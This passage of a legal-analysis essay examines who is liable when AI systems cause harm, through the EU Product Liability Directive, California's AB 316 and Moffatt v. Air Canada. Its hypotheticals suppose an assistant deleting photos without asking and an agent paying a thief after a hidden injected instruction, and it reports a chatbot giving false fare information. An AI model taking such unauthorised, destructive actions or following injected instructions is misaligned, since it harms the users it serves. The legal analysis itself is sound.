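A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive does not mention guardrails, so the family would have to argue that people expect an assistant not to delete their photos without asking. The recitals support this argument to some extent. Under them, people can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour is liable for harmful behaviour.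 A warning in the manual that the assistant may delete files would not by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

The family might also claim from the maker of the guardrail. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", a court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat guardrails the same way. A lot may depend on how the maker described the product, since that also affects what people may expect of it. A checker sold as a way to enforce the customer's own rules has arguably done its job when it enforces them, even if a needed rule is missing, but a product advertised as stopping destructive actions, as Crane says Cursor's was, has failed if it lets one through.

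If the assistant's manufacturer built the guardrail into its product, the guardrail's maker can also avoid paying by proving that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. This defence could well succeed if the manufacturer wrote the rules and forgot the photos. The family would still have a claim against the manufacturer.

The Directive limits other excuses. If a thief's hidden instruction triggered the deletion, the thief's involvement would not reduce what the manufacturer owed for its own defective product. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. It is not enough to prove that the manufacturer itself didn't know. This defence would not cover prompt injection, which is too well known, or a gap in the rules that somebody could find by reading them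 carefully.

The family might find it hard to prove how an AI system went wrong, so the Directive helps them. Once they have a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect is likely for the court to presume one. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. A rule checker's log could settle much of the argument, because it records the proposed deletion and the rules that allowed it.

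Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. In Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024), Alexander Kennedy of the law firm Clifford Chance said the aim was to ensure that some business in the EU can always be held liable. That is broadly true for injuries and lost personal data, but not for stolen deposits.

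### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still use any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far other people were at fault.

A tenant in California who sued the agency for negligence would therefore still have to show that it owed her a duty of care, that it was careless and that this caused her loss. The agency could not defend itself by saying that the AI agent decided on its own to pay the thief, but it could argue that no reasonable business would have foreseen the payment. AB 316 doesn't decide whether a gap in the rules is negligent, so the two sides would probably argue about that. The agency would have a weak case, because criminals were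 sending businesses false bank details long before AI agents existed, and a careful business would confirm a new account before paying into it.

She could also sue the model's developer, since AB 316 covers developers. But she would need to show that the developer was careless, for example by ignoring a known weakness. Courts in California, as in many other places, are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence between strangers.

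Whether AB 316 applies to a guardrail's maker is less clear. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, and a checker that only evaluates written rules may not fit that definition. This probably makes little difference, because the maker would have the better argument that its software did what the agency told it to do.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns a chatbot's statement, not an agent's action. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

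In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay a customer C$812.02, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had given inaccurate information. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

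Moffatt won his claim of negligent misrepresentation without having to explain why the chatbot got Air Canada's policy wrong. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

The tenant could not simply copy Moffatt's claim, because the agent in her case made a payment and told her nothing. Her case would be closer to his if the agent had told her the money was going to her own account, and she had therefore waited until it was too late to stop the payment. The tribunal did not decide that companies are responsible for whatever their AI does, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Lawyers often read the decision that way, though, and it is a sensible prediction, since it would be odd to hold a company responsible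 for what its chatbot says but not for the payments its agent makes.

### Does the supplier's contract bind the injured person?

A contract between the agency and its supplier generally binds only the two of them. If it makes the agency responsible for every gap in the rules, the agency can't claim from the supplier for those gaps, but the tenant keeps any claims she has against either company. For claims covered by the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A small software company can agree with a manufacturer using its software that the manufacturer won't recover the cost of a defect from it, but the injured person can still claim from both.

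The supplier's contract with the agency can affect her indirectly. Many supply contracts require the customer to reimburse the supplier if an outsider sues it, so the agency could end up paying for a successful claim against the supplier. If she sued the supplier for negligence, the supplier could also use the contract as evidence that it had reasonably relied on the agency to write suitable rules. And if the agency had no money left, the cap on what it could claim from the supplier would leave less to share among the tenants.

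Her own agreement with the agency is different because she is a party to it. It might include a clause excusing the agency from mistakes made by its software. Under EU consumer law, unfair terms do not bind consumers, and a clause that let the agency keep her €2,000 after paying a thief may well be unfair. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not settle this kind of question. Air Canada tried to rely on its own terms but never provided a copy of the relevant ones, and the tribunal would not accept the airline's description of them without it.
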